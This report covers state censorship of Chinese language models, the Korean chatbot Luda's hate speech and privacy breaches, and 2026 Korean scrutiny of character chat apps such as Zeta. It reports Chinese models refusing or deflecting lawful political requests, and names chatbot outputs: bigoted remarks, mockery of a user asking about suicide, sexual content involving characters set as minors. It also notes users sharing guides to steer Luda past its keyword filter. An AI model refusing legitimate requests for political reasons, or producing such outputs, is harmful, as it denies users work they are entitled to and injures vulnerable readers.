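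By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a research institute. The CAC also checks models after their release. Specialised CAC teams audited models for "appropriate responses" to political questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment report cited by Pan and Xu. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the CAC reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking political and pornographic content.

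Companion products go through the same process, even those for small children. The China Media Project obtained records of a safety test for Talking Tom, an AI toy cat. The toy ran on a language model from a company whose main model had apparently completed its filing in December 2023, but the toy's makers still tested the finished product with hundreds of questions. Most were questions a child might ask, such as how to spell "elephant", but others were about Mao Zedong Thought, Taiwan and Tiananmen.

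When a tester said that Xi was autocratic, the toy cat replied that this was "completely wrong", praised Xi's achievements and suggested talking about something happier. It did not reply to a mention of the "Beijing Tiananmen incident". When a tester mentioned Taiwanese separatists, the model wrote an answer but the toy did not speak it, so a second filter must have blocked the answer before it reached the loudspeaker. The 2026 Measures have since added rules specific to companion services.

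### How Chinese models answer now

Most of the recent research tests general-purpose models, not companion chatbots. It is relevant because character apps run on such models, although each app may add its own filters.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each 100 times. The questions covered protests, dissidents and web pages the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology or different customers can't fully explain it.

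ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the four Chinese models, was a version released before the 2023 rules took effect. That suggests the rules made a difference, but one model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the result. They say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

A stricter test changes only the place. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, then swapped the names of the cities and the government while leaving the rest alone. These are the percentages of requests that the models refused in English:

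| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Kimi, a Chinese model, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but only advice about official channels for the same petition in a Chinese city. American models were also more cautious about China, though much less so.

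Liu and colleagues also separated criticism from organising. Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests that would help people act together and 33 percent of requests that only expressed a view. They even refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. This resembles what earlier research found about Chinese censors, who often tolerate complaints but suppress anything that could bring people together. The models were more restrictive, however, and refused 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without organising anybody. Three of the four models could nearly always tell criticism from organising when asked to classify it, so an inability to distinguish them doesn't explain the refusals.

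Refusals have also become a poorer measure of control. In the Chinese version of the experiment, 23 percent of answers deflected the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to newer models and found that most recent Chinese ones, though not DeepSeek's latest, rarely refuse. They often endorse the official position instead, more so in Chinese than in English. But GLM-5.3 Flash, also Chinese, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the evidence. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that interpret images.

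It is less clear whether these restrictions are in the model itself or in a filter outside it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics through the company's own service, which sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". This suggests an outside filter, like Turing Robot's word list. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this interpretation, because a copy of R1 on Amazon's servers did not give the unusual answers about China that R1 otherwise gave. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which the censorship carried over to other models that had learned from R1, which an outside filter could not cause. DeepSeek probably used both a filter and training. A foreign company that builds a companion on a Chinese model would avoid the filter but not the censorship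 learned in training.

### A fault or a gag

BabyQ's answers would now be a safety failure under Chinese law. The 2023 rules make a provider responsible for what its model writes, and mocking the Party is hard to reconcile with upholding "core socialist values". On this reading, filtering political replies serves the same purpose as filtering racist ones. This argument has some merit even for people who dislike the law. Tencent had put a cartoon penguin in front of a huge audience without knowing what it would say, and a chatbot that draws its replies from internet text nobody has read can produce insults aimed at users as well as at a political party.

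The other reading is that the replies harmed nobody and the harm began with the filter. BabyQ did not threaten anyone or reveal any secrets, and the users who posted its answers seem to have enjoyed them.

Researchers have looked for ways to tell censorship from safety. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) removes the political details from a prompt and checks whether the model still refuses. If the model now answers, those details probably caused the refusal. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) asks models for text based on 50 claims that are critical of China but factually grounded, and compares the results with those for other political topics. Ten of the 19 models treated the China claims and the other topics much alike, but the benchmark attributes part of two Chinese developers' apparent caution to censorship rather than safety.

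The first reading describes the law correctly, but the evidence on who gets hurt favours the second. A defender of the rules could answer that a petition in Shanghai is more dangerous to Chinese stability than one in Canada, so a model should treat them differently. That defence counts a threat to the government's control as a harm to the public, which the critics dispute. It also doesn't explain why a model should turn down peaceful petitions in the government's favour, or refuse travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, as DeepSeek did for Pan and Xu.

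False answers are the worst cases because they give users no sign that anything is missing. When Reuters asked BabyQ about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate who had died a month earlier, it changed the subject. In Pan and Xu's tests, a Chinese model described Liu as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

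## Luda: hateful replies and private conversations used as training data

Luda was a student character that the Seoul company Scatter Lab ran as a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. In under three weeks, it gave several groups of people good reason to complain. Users posted guides to abusing it sexually. It insulted lesbians, Black people and disabled people. Its replies were also sentences that young women had written in private chats, not knowing that a company would reuse them. These failures had different causes and victims, and the authorities punished only the misuse of private chats.

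### Nineteen days on Facebook Messenger

Scatter Lab made apps that analysed people's messages before it made a chatbot. It had raised more than 6.4 billion won (about $5 million) from investors including the games company NCSOFT, according to Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*. It launched the chatbot, Luda, on December 23, 2020, and promoted it as everyone's first AI friend. Luda wrote in the slang of a 20-year-old and remembered details from earlier in a conversation.

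By early January, Luda had more than 320,000 users, 85 percent of them teenagers, as Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* They had held 70 million "conversations" with it, about 220 each, so the company was probably counting single messages.

The first public row began on December 30, when a post about sexualising Luda appeared on Arca.live, a forum used mostly by men. Users of other forums posted instructions for turning Luda into a "sex slave", with screenshots as proof that the instructions worked. Soon people were also sharing screenshots of Luda's hostile remarks about minorities.

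On January 8, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, defended Luda on the development team's blog. He wrote that he had expected the controversy and that Luda, like a person, would need time to learn how to behave, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021).

By January 10, users of Science of Love, Scatter Lab's dating-advice app, were protesting that their KakaoTalk chats had leaked. People reported seeing real names and bank account numbers, and a hashtag campaign called for Luda's removal. The Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association asked for a suspension on January 11, as Lim reported in *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy*. The company suspended Luda that day.

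By then Luda had attracted over 750,000 users, more than twice as many as in early January. Some of the new users may have wanted to see whether the screenshots were real.

Oh points out that Scatter Lab kept Luda running through the complaints about sex and hate speech and suspended it only after the privacy allegations. This suggests that the privacy allegations prompted the suspension, but the complaints came within days of one another, and the company apologized for the discriminatory remarks. On January 15, it announced that it would destroy Luda's database and conversation model.

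### Abuse of a female persona

Luda had a filter that rejected certain words. The guides showed users how to steer the chatbot towards sex anyway, and Kim conceded that a keyword filter could not stop every inappropriate conversation.

It is hard to say how common this was. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, used 609 screenshots that people had posted in an online forum devoted to Luda during its first run. Three Korean speakers had sorted them by type:

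| Type of conversation | Screenshots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Between friends | 171 | 28% |
| Perversion or harassment | 84 | 14% |
| Between romantic partners | 80 | 13% |
| Hate speech or social issues | 59 | 10% |
| Ice-breaking | 52 | 9% |
| Other | 163 | 27% |

The same people judged that in 300 of the chats, nearly half, the user wasn't testing Luda. In another 59, the user was playing at dating Luda or "taming" it (coaxing the character to obey). Since people chose which chats to post, the harassment figure could be well above or below the rate in private. But clearly more than one or two users abused Luda.

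One of the main disputes that January was whether swearing at Luda or sexually harassing it harmed anyone. Kim argued that the gender of the user or the AI made little difference when a human abused an AI in these ways. This is reasonable if the only possible victim is the program, which selected its replies from a database of sentences.

Feminist critics argued that a product that looks like a young woman and puts up with anything encourages men to expect the same of women. Oh asks why Scatter Lab made its chatbot a 20-year-old woman and drew it as a slender girl with big eyes and a crop top. She groups Luda with voice assistants such as Siri, which used to answer a sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could".

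Kim replied that the company was considering both a male and a female chatbot and that the female one was ready first. Scatter Lab later added a male character, a 25-year-old art student called Kang Da-on, which supports his account. But his reply doesn't really address Oh's concern, which is about what the female character was like.

Oh gives no evidence that men who abused Luda went on to treat women worse, which would have strengthened her argument. But some women had a more direct complaint. South Korea's data protection regulator, the PIPC, found that Luda chose its replies from sentences written by women in their twenties, so a man who coaxed a sexual reply out of Luda was probably reading something a real woman had written to someone she trusted.

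People also disagreed about whom to blame. Lee Jae-woong, who founded the web portal Daum, wrote on January 9 that the company was a bigger problem than the users because it had released a service that fell below socially accepted standards. His post appears in Choi's *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*.

Kim's own defence supports Lee's case because it shows that Scatter Lab had foreseen the abuse. He wrote that earlier products had made it obvious that people would talk to Luda in unacceptable ways, and that the company planned to train the chatbot on these hostile messages, with first results due by the end of March. Scatter Lab still released Luda to a mostly teenage audience with a filter it knew to be inadequate.

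### Insults from a store of private messages

Luda told one user that it "really hates" lesbians and found them creepy. It told others that it hated Black people and that the people behind the #MeToo movement were ignorant. South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech* also reports that Luda said it would "rather die" than live as a disabled person.

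Many reports compared this to Tay, which had learned its racism from Twitter users. Kim rejected the comparison because Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations. He was probably right, but this makes the company's position worse, because if users had not taught Luda these opinions, the opinions came from material that Scatter Lab had selected.

Some of the replies may not have been about minorities when somebody first wrote them. Retrieval can make a sentence bigoted by placing it after a question it wasn't written to answer. "I really hate them, they're creepy" names no group and could have been about an animal. When a user asked about transgender people, Luda complained about being asked the same question again and said it had already answered that it didn't like them, which sounds like one side of a couple's argument.

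That can't explain every case, though. The 100 million private sentences must have included some real prejudice, written by people who expected only one person to read it.

A teenager who had just asked Luda about people like herself could not tell whether a hateful reply had been retrieved by accident or reflected a stored prejudice. The remark about disability contains no slur that a filter could catch and is phrased as a preference about the speaker's own life, but it implies to a disabled reader that a life like theirs is worse than death.

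Scatter Lab apologised and said that the remarks did not reflect the company's thinking, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021). That was no doubt true. SimSimi's developer had said something similar about its users' insults, but those users had typed their sentences for a chatbot to repeat, whereas Luda was trained on private conversations.

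### From dating advice to chatbot

The sentences came from two apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users could upload their KakaoTalk conversation with someone, and the app would estimate how much that person liked them. Science of Love had 7.5 million downloads by 2020, according to Verdict.

The PIPC found that between February 2020 and January 2021 Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, an average of nearly 16,000 each, to develop and run Luda.

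Scatter Lab trained Luda's algorithms on all 9.4 billion sentences from the private conversations it had collected. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) found that the company had made no attempt to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in them.

It also copied the sentences written by women in their twenties, about 100 million or roughly one in a hundred, into the database from which Luda picked its replies.

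The reply store was the more dangerous of the two because Luda repeated its contents word for word. Suppose Minji once wrote to Jun, "I'm outside. It's building 3, flat 302, right?" Jun later uploads their chat to find out whether she likes him. A year later, a stranger asks Luda where it is, and Luda replies with Minji's message, which reveals Jun's address.

Minji never installed the app. Oh notes that Scatter Lab could at most claim the consent of the person who uploaded a conversation, and that the other person had no way of knowing about the upload.

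Scatter Lab disputed how much had leaked. In an August 2021 interview in Daum's *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, it said that it had removed "all the letters and numbers" from the database at the outset, and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were either manipulated or "mosaics". If "letters" meant the Latin alphabet, this would have removed email addresses and most phone numbers but left names written in Korean. Screenshots are easy to fake, so the company may well be right about some of them. But the PIPC did not have to rely on them, because it had investigated how the company handled the data.

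Some of the conversations had also been public for more than a year before Luda existed. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab kept 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences and an AI model on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The sentences contained 22 given names and 34 place names, as well as people's sex and their relationship to the person they were writing to. English accounts differ on how precise the place names were. The Korean-language *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service’s Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) describes them as districts and neighbourhoods. A stranger could do little with a given name and a neighbourhood, but someone who knew the person might recognise them.

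None of the services checked users' ages. Scatter Lab collected data on 48,000 children under 14 through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Luda, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). The total is 207,000, though a child who used two of the services may be counted twice.

After the news broke, one reviewer of Science of Love wrote that they had never felt such fear in their life. Slate quoted the review in an article listed under *Incident 106* in the AI Incident Database.

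### The eight violations

The PIPC announced its decision on April 28, 2021, about 100 days after it began investigating. It was the first time that South Korea had penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Asia Business Daily lists these violations:

| Where | What Scatter Lab did |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to inform users clearly and obtain their consent |
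| Text At and Science of Love | Collected data on children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Kept the data of people who had closed their accounts |
| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to delete or set apart the data of people inactive for over a year |
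| Luda | Collected data on children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Luda | Used KakaoTalk conversations beyond the purpose for which it had collected them |
| GitHub | Published data that could help to identify people |

The penalty consisted of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won. Five of the eight violations concerned the dating apps, which had attracted far less attention than the chatbot.

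The PIPC's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said the debate had been unusually intense and even the experts the commission consulted had disagreed. The case was difficult largely because Scatter Lab claimed that it had permission to use the conversations, or didn't need it.

### Had the users agreed?

The company's argument from consent went roughly like this:

1. The privacy policies of Text At and Science of Love said that the company could use the data it collected for "new service development".
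2. Users accepted the policy when they logged in.
3. Luda was a new service.
4. Users had therefore agreed to the use of their conversations for Luda.

Nobody disputed the first step, and the third is hard to deny, but the PIPC rejected the second. It held that users did not explicitly consent to something like Luda by logging in to an app with those words in its policy. They could not have foreseen from such a phrase that their chats would go into a chatbot, and this use exposed them to harm they could not predict. As Park summarises the decision, people had hardly agreed to a new service that might reveal their conversations to others.

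Civic groups had made a simpler argument against the same step in January. They said the law requires separate consent for each item, so a line under the login button could not be enough. Choi reports their statement in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*.

Under the PIPC's reasoning, Jun's consent might have been valid if the login screen had described Luda better. It is much harder to see how anything Jun clicked could count as Minji's consent.

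Scatter Lab's second defence did not depend on consent. Korean law lets a company use pseudonymised data for scientific research without asking for consent. A company pseudonymises data by removing or replacing identifying details, so that nobody can tell whom the data is about without extra information. Scatter Lab said that it had pseudonymised the conversations and that training an AI model was scientific research.

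This defence works only if both claims are true. The PIPC rejected the first because it found names and addresses in the training data and no pseudonymisation in the reply store. The Seoul Eastern District Court rejected both in the users' civil suit on June 12, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

Teaching a model which replies fit which messages looks something like research, even if a company does it for profit. The research claim is less plausible for sending Minji's sentence to a stranger, because that is just running a product.

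The PIPC treated the sentences on GitHub as pseudonymised, perhaps because the surnames were missing. That did not help the company, because the law forbids sharing pseudonymised data containing details that could identify a person.

Park thinks the rules are too strict. He argues that it is practically impossible to find and remove every personal detail in free text, and that a company can't easily tell how much removal is enough. He wants the law interpreted so that companies are punished for missing something only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This is a fair point about companies that make a serious attempt, but a poor defence of Scatter Lab, which according to the PIPC had made no such attempt with its training data. Park is a partner at Shin & Kim, a law firm that advises companies on such questions, and the firm's note on the case recommends pseudonymisation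 as a way to use data for new services.

### 172 won each

If we divide the PIPC's penalty by the number of app users whose conversations Scatter Lab took, we get

$$\frac{103{,}300{,}000}{600{,}000} \approx 172 \text{ won}$$

per person, or about 15 US cents. If each of them had uploaded a chat with just one other person, it would be 86 won for each person affected. None of this money went to them.

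The court awarded 100,000 to 400,000 won to each user who sued, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. These awards are about 580 to 2,300 times the penalty per person.

But only people who sued could get compensation. About 400 had joined the suit when it began in January 2021. If all of them had stayed and received the maximum, Scatter Lab would owe 160 million won, about one and a half times the PIPC's penalty. At the minimum, it would owe 40 million. If all 600,000 users had won even the minimum, it would have owed 60 billion won, more than nine times what investors had put into the company.

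From the start, the plaintiffs had to worry that evidence would be destroyed. Buaeri reports in *Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed* that users petitioned the president's office on January 12 to have the data destroyed. Scatter Lab then promised to destroy Luda's reply store and model once the investigations ended. Many angry users wanted this, but it could also have removed the proof that a particular person's messages were in them. The plaintiffs therefore asked the court to preserve both the reply store and the original conversations, according to Kang in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*.

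The first judgment took nearly four and a half years. Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025. Hogan Lovells lists the case as under appeal, and no ruling is known.

### Why nobody answered for the insults

On February 3, 2021, civic groups asked the National Human Rights Commission of Korea to investigate the privacy violations and Luda's remarks about women and minorities. The groups included lawyers' and digital rights organisations and a coalition campaigning for a general anti-discrimination law, which South Korea did not have. Lee names them in *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

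The commission dismissed the complaint. According to Lee's *Human Rights Commission "Cannot Investigate Hate Speech as It Is Not a Person"*, the commission's reason was that it could not investigate Luda's hate speech because Luda was not a person. It also declined to examine whether public bodies, including the PIPC, had failed to protect people, but said it was considering the case as a subject for policy work.

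The groups replied that the commission had misunderstood both AI and responsibility. They have a strong case on responsibility, because people at Scatter Lab had chosen the sentences, built the program that selected them and released it to the public. The commission may have had sound legal reasons for reading its powers narrowly, but the fact that Luda is not a person does not explain why the commission could not examine the company.

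As a result, the people whose messages Scatter Lab had reused could turn to a regulator and a court, but a disabled teenager who had read Luda's remark could turn to neither. Data protection law does not protect that teenager indirectly either. If Scatter Lab had obtained proper consent from everyone and removed every name, Luda could still have given the same insulting replies without breaking any of the rules in the PIPC's decision.

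### Too little law or too much

The civic groups wanted clear legal rules for AI because they did not trust companies to behave ethically out of goodwill. They also blamed the government, which they said had revised the data laws to promote a "big data industry" (Daum, *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection*, 2021).

Others feared an overreaction. Namgung Hoon of Kakao Games thought Luda was an attractive start for a young industry and worried that regulation would stifle innovation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Games' Namgung Hoon on AI 'Iruda' Controversy*. The ethics association took a middle position and asked Scatter Lab to fix the chatbot and release it again.

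Namgung's worry proved more justified for data than for characters. The PIPC's decision didn't stop companies from building a chatbot with a chatty student persona, and Scatter Lab itself built another one within two years. But the decision made it riskier to use text collected for one product in another, which is a real burden for small companies that can't easily get conversations any other way.

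The data protection law has since become somewhat more favourable to the industry. On August 27, 2026, the National Assembly passed an amendment that creates a lawful basis for using personal information to develop AI "in the public interest", as the PIPC announced in *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026). A company that wanted to train a companion chatbot on private messages would still have to show that doing so was in the public interest.

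### Luda 2.0

Scatter Lab spent most of 2021 and 2022 rebuilding Luda. It published its own ethical guidelines in early 2022 and replaced them that August with a checklist, which it wrote with a government research institute, academics, lawyers and civic groups.

Luda 2.0 officially launched on October 27, 2022, on Scatter Lab's own platform instead of Facebook Messenger. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that it used a generative model, Luda Gen 1. Scatter Lab said that the chatbot no longer sent sentences written by people and that the company had pseudonymised the personal information in its training data. The company also introduced measures against abuse, based on the checklist.

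These changes dealt most directly with the privacy failure. Luda no longer had a store of messages to draw on, so it could not retrieve Minji's sentence and send it to a stranger. But a generative model can still reproduce pieces of its training text, so the pseudonymisation mattered too.

For hateful and otherwise unsafe replies, the company published a number. It took a random sample of Luda's replies and judged 99.56 percent of them safe, against a target of 99 percent, Asia Business Daily reports. That leaves about one unsafe reply in 227. If unsafe replies turned up at random, someone who received 100 replies in a day would have a

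$$1 - 0.9956^{100} \approx 36\%$$

chance of seeing at least one. In 70 million replies, roughly the traffic of Luda's first two weeks, there would be about 308,000.

That may still be a large improvement, but there is no comparable figure for the first Luda. A random sample also consists mostly of ordinary chat. The replies that led to Luda's shutdown were to people who asked it about lesbians or disabled people, often to see what it would say, and the rate for such questions could be much worse than the average. A separate test on hostile and sensitive questions would have been more informative.

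Scatter Lab's new Luda was still a lively female student, and by 2023 its users were spending about 16 minutes a day with it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*. The company has since become better known for Zeta, a character chat app.

Oh finds a contradiction in the checklist, which presents Luda as technology in some places and as a "precious friend" in others. The checklist quotes users who wrote to the company after the suspension. One 21-year-old had talked to Luda for only four days before it disappeared and missed it terribly. Messages were still arriving in June 2021, on the day Scatter Lab had chosen as Luda's birthday.

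## Sexual content and minors on character chat apps

Scatter Lab wrote Luda's character itself, but users write the characters on Zeta, the app the company is now best known for. In the autumn of 2026, Korean lawmakers and regulators challenged the company over sexual conversations that teenagers could have with these characters. In China, two makers of the app Alien Chat went to prison over similar conversations, although the case did not depend on the users' age. In both countries, a model had written the text for a single reader, and nobody had checked it first.

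### How character chat works

To make a character, a user describes its personality, its relationship to the person who will talk to it and the situation in which they meet. Zeta calls this description a "plot". Other users can then chat with the character.

Each time a user sends a message, the app gives a language model the company's instructions (the system prompt), the creator's description of the character and the conversation so far, and the model uses all three to write its reply. A reviewer can read the description before the character goes live, but can't review conversations that haven't happened yet.

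A character's description doesn't determine whether a conversation becomes sexual. Suppose someone creates Dohyun, a 26-year-old chef snowed in at a mountain hut with a rival from cooking school. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with this description, but one user might spend the evening arguing with Dohyun about soup while another turns the scene towards sex. Important details can also appear late in a conversation. If a description gives no age for a character, the model may supply one in its twentieth reply.

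The approved text also makes up less and less of what the model reads. If the description has 600 words and each exchange adds 60, its share after $n$ exchanges, leaving out the company's instructions, is

$$\frac{600}{600 + 60n},$$

which is half after 10 exchanges and 9 percent after 100. A model doesn't give every word equal weight, so this is only a rough guide to the description's influence.

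Checking characters in advance is still worthwhile because it can keep out sexual pictures, or a romantic scene with a character described as a child. But advance checks would have worked better for SimSimi than they do for character chat apps, which write new sentences in every conversation. SimSimi repeated sentences its users had taught it, so checking each one once would have covered every later use.

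People can't read every conversation as it happens. Zeta's users spent 110 million hours on the app in February 2026, according to figures that a lawmaker quoted in 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 제타·SNS 청소년 보호부터 인앱결제까지⋯플랫폼 책임 도마(종합)*. At 160 working hours a month, it would take nearly 690,000 people to follow them all, or 69,000 if each could follow ten at once. Software therefore has to do most of the checking. It has to consider the whole conversation, because "All right, come here" is harmless in one scene and sexual in another.

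### Zeta and Crack

Zeta is the largest character chat app in South Korea, and Crack, from the company Wrtn Technologies, is the second largest. 이 (2026), in *'AI 친구' 찾는 10대 수십만명…청소년 보호 입법 첫발*, gives these figures from the data service Mobile Index:

| | Zeta | Crack |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly users, first half of 2026 | 1.29 million | 530,000 |
| Teenage users, August 2026 | 923,956 | 257,635 |
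| Teenagers' share of users, August 2026 | 58.3% | 47.8% |
| Growth in teenage users since January | 29.3% | 4.7% |

Teenagers are thus the core of the market, and any rule that shut them out would cost Zeta more than half its users.

Zeta's default setting, "Safe Mode", is supposed to block content that Korean law treats as harmful to young people. The other setting, "Unlimited Mode", allows freer expression, and only users who have proved that they are adults can turn it on (이, 2026, *韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다*). This arrangement works only if Safe Mode controls what the model writes during a conversation.

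### September 2026: a bill and a promise

On September 8, a committee of the National Assembly took up two bills that Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party had proposed in June. One would amend the AI Basic Act to bring the protection of children into national AI policy. The other, which would affect chatbot companies more directly, would amend the law on information networks. It would provide for age and identity checks, guardian consent, limits on how and for how long minors use chatbots, and access to records of their conversations. Companies would also have to report and respond to emergencies, including sexual exploitation and abuse.

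The bills try to fill a gap in existing Korean law, which mostly deals with harmful content after it has appeared. That approach suits a video or a web page better than an ongoing conversation.

Access to conversation records could be the most intrusive part, depending largely on who would receive which records and when. A parent who can read the records may discover that an app is sending a 14-year-old sexual messages, but may also learn what the child has confided about being gay or about trouble at home.

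On the same day, Wrtn announced that from early 2027 it would limit teenagers to three hours a day on Crack and 100,000 won a month in spending, unless a guardian agreed to more. It also planned extra filters and safety instructions for the model.

In March the children's charity ChildFund Korea (초록우산) surveyed 3,300 young people aged 14 and over about generative chatbots. When it asked which protection they needed most, 39.7 percent chose limits on entering personal information, 28.9 percent chose blocking dangerous questions and answers, and only 6.2 percent chose a time limit. Teenagers have an obvious interest in avoiding time limits, but a time limit doesn't change what a chatbot writes before the limit is reached.

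South Korea had no common rule on what a chatbot may discuss with a minor, and each company was setting its own standards (김, 2026, *친구처럼 다가온 'AI 캐릭터챗'…청소년 지킬 '보호자'는 어디에*). The country's media regulator, the Broadcasting Media Communications Commission, planned to offer companies a ready-made filter based on harmful material from past reviews. It was also considering an age check that would tell a company whether a user was an adult without revealing the user's name or date of birth.

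### October 2026: characters set as minors

In October, Zeta faced more specific complaints that it had generated sexual conversations involving characters set as minors, according to 이데일리's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026). In response, Scatter Lab planned to introduce the limits Wrtn had already chosen, three hours a day and 100,000 won a month, by the end of the year. It also promised a system to block harmful conversations.

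Only the blocking system addresses that complaint. A sexual conversation with a character who is supposed to be 15 is objectionable whether the user is 15 or 45. Limits on teenagers' time and spending don't stop the 45-year-old, and neither does checking users' ages. The company has to control the character's age and what the model writes about the character.

The time limit may also be loose. If Zeta's 110 million hours of use in February came from its 1.29 million monthly users, they averaged about 85 hours each, or three hours a day. This estimate is rough because the two figures may not cover the same people, but if it is close, the limit lets a teenager use Zeta about as much as the average user already does.

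The National Assembly's science and communications committee called Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, as a witness on the risks of AI chatbots for its annual audit of the media regulator on October 12. He did not attend, and he also missed the education committee's audit later that month, citing travel abroad both times. The science committee had also called him in 2025, over sexual and violent content on Zeta, but that session broke down before anyone could question him.

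Lawmakers discussed Zeta without him. Lee Ju-hee of the Democratic Party wanted mandatory age checks and parental consent, as 안 and 서 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] 이주희 "청소년 AI 챗봇 제타, 보호장치 시급"*. Lee's main worry was that children talk to the program where neither parents nor teachers can step in. The regulator's chair, Kim Jong-cheol, agreed in principle and promised to work on changes to the law.

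The office of another lawmaker, Kim Sun-min, had tested the safeguards using an account without adult verification and with Safe Mode turned on. When the tester asked whether they should die, the character mocked them, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] AI 캐릭터챗, 보호모드 켜도 '자살 조롱'*. The exchange shows that Safe Mode could miss a message that any filter for teenagers ought to catch, though one conversation can't show how often it fails, and the test did not concern sexual content.

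Kim also said that people had made 119 complaints about character chat, and 76 were still under review. One had been pending for 494 days, since early June 2025. She asked for deadlines and for a register of character chat companies.

A separate body, the Broadcasting Media Communications Review Commission, judges content. On October 21 it met 15 companies that run AI chat services and described what its monitoring had found. Some problems were in material a reviewer could have checked in advance, such as profiles or scene descriptions that hinted at sex and pictures that exposed characters' bodies. Others arose only in conversation, when a model answered suggestive messages with detailed sexual descriptions.

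The commission told the companies that the harm varied with the model they chose and how they set up characters and scenes, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 채팅서 성적 대화·선정적 캐릭터 확산...11월 심의*. It asked them to check both users' messages and the model's replies, and to clearly separate and label adult content. It also wanted proper age checks, such as verification by mobile phone, instead of letting users type in their own age. The companies agreed that teenagers needed protection but said start-ups had few staff to provide it.

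Lack of staff is a reasonable argument for more time or for shared tools like the regulator's filter. The argument is weaker coming from the market leader, because its appeal to teenagers was well known and its filter on Luda had already proved weak.

### November 2026: notices and a missing app

By November 17, the review commission had notified Scatter Lab, Wrtn and other companies that it was considering whether to designate their services as media harmful to youth. In South Korea, designated material must carry a label, and nobody may supply it to people under 19. The commission was still collecting the companies' responses and planned to decide the cases together, as 이 (2026) reported in *[AI는 지금] '19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐*. No decision is known as of early December.

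If a designation covered all of Zeta, the app would lose most of its users. If it covered only particular characters, Scatter Lab could move them behind the adult check and keep its teenage users, but the commission would again be judging character descriptions rather than the replies the model generates.

On November 17 Scatter Lab announced a trust and safety team that reports directly to Kim Jong-yoon. It said half of its main AI developers would work on models for checking content and conversations. The company will check each plot when a creator writes it, when the creator releases it and when the app shows it to users, and will give it an age rating. A separate model is supposed to stop inappropriate replies during a chat. These measures add detail to the company's October promise to block harmful conversations, but it has not published the new system's error rate, which would be the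 best way to judge it.

By then, Zeta had already disappeared from Apple's App Store. Scatter Lab announced on November 7 that new users could no longer download the iPhone app but could use the website. People who already had the app could keep using and paying for it.

Apple tightened its rules at about the same time. On October 16 it clarified in its guidelines that developers must prevent and remove AI-generated sexual images of people made without their consent. In early November it announced that its age-rating questionnaire would ask whether an app lets a virtual companion exchange romantic or sexual content with users. Apps that do must be rated at least 18+. The question took effect on November 16, and developers have until January 12, 2027 to answer it.

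The new rating alone probably doesn't explain Zeta's removal. Zeta disappeared nine days before the question appeared and two months before the deadline, and Wrtn's apps stayed in the store. Three foreign apps, PolyBuzz, Tipsy Chat and Chai, had disappeared in October, according to a competitor's data cited in *애플 심사 강화에 다운 막힌 '제타'?* (이, 2026). These earlier disappearances suggest a wider review. Scatter Lab understands that the removal concerned standards for protecting users in foreign markets, but said that Apple had not given it a specific reason.

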